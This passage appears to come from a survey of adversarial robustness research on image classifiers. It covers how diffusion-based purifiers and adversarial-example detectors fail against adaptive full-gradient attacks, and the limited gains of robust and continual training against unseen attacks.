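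Purifiers are even weaker against attacks designed to defeat them. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, attacks that pass gradients through every denoising step can break them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purification as particularly vulnerable when the attacker computes those gradients accurately, which takes a lot of memory.

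Detectors have the same weakness. *Learning to Verify* (2026) proposes a detector that, like Wang and colleagues' AC-GAN, judges an image in light of the class the victim predicted. It warns that detectors can look effective against fixed attacks but fail once an attacker optimises against their score. It therefore recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector doesn't look effective only because it was tested against a weak attack.

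Other researchers try to make the classifier itself resist attacks it has not seen. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, noted that most such work covered changes too small to see. It also noted that penalties which improved resistance to unseen attacks lowered accuracy on clean images. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still finds only limited gains from training on several kinds of attack, changing the loss or combining models. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes updating a deployed classifier whenever a new kind of attack appears. The classifier remains exposed to that attack until the defender has examples of it.
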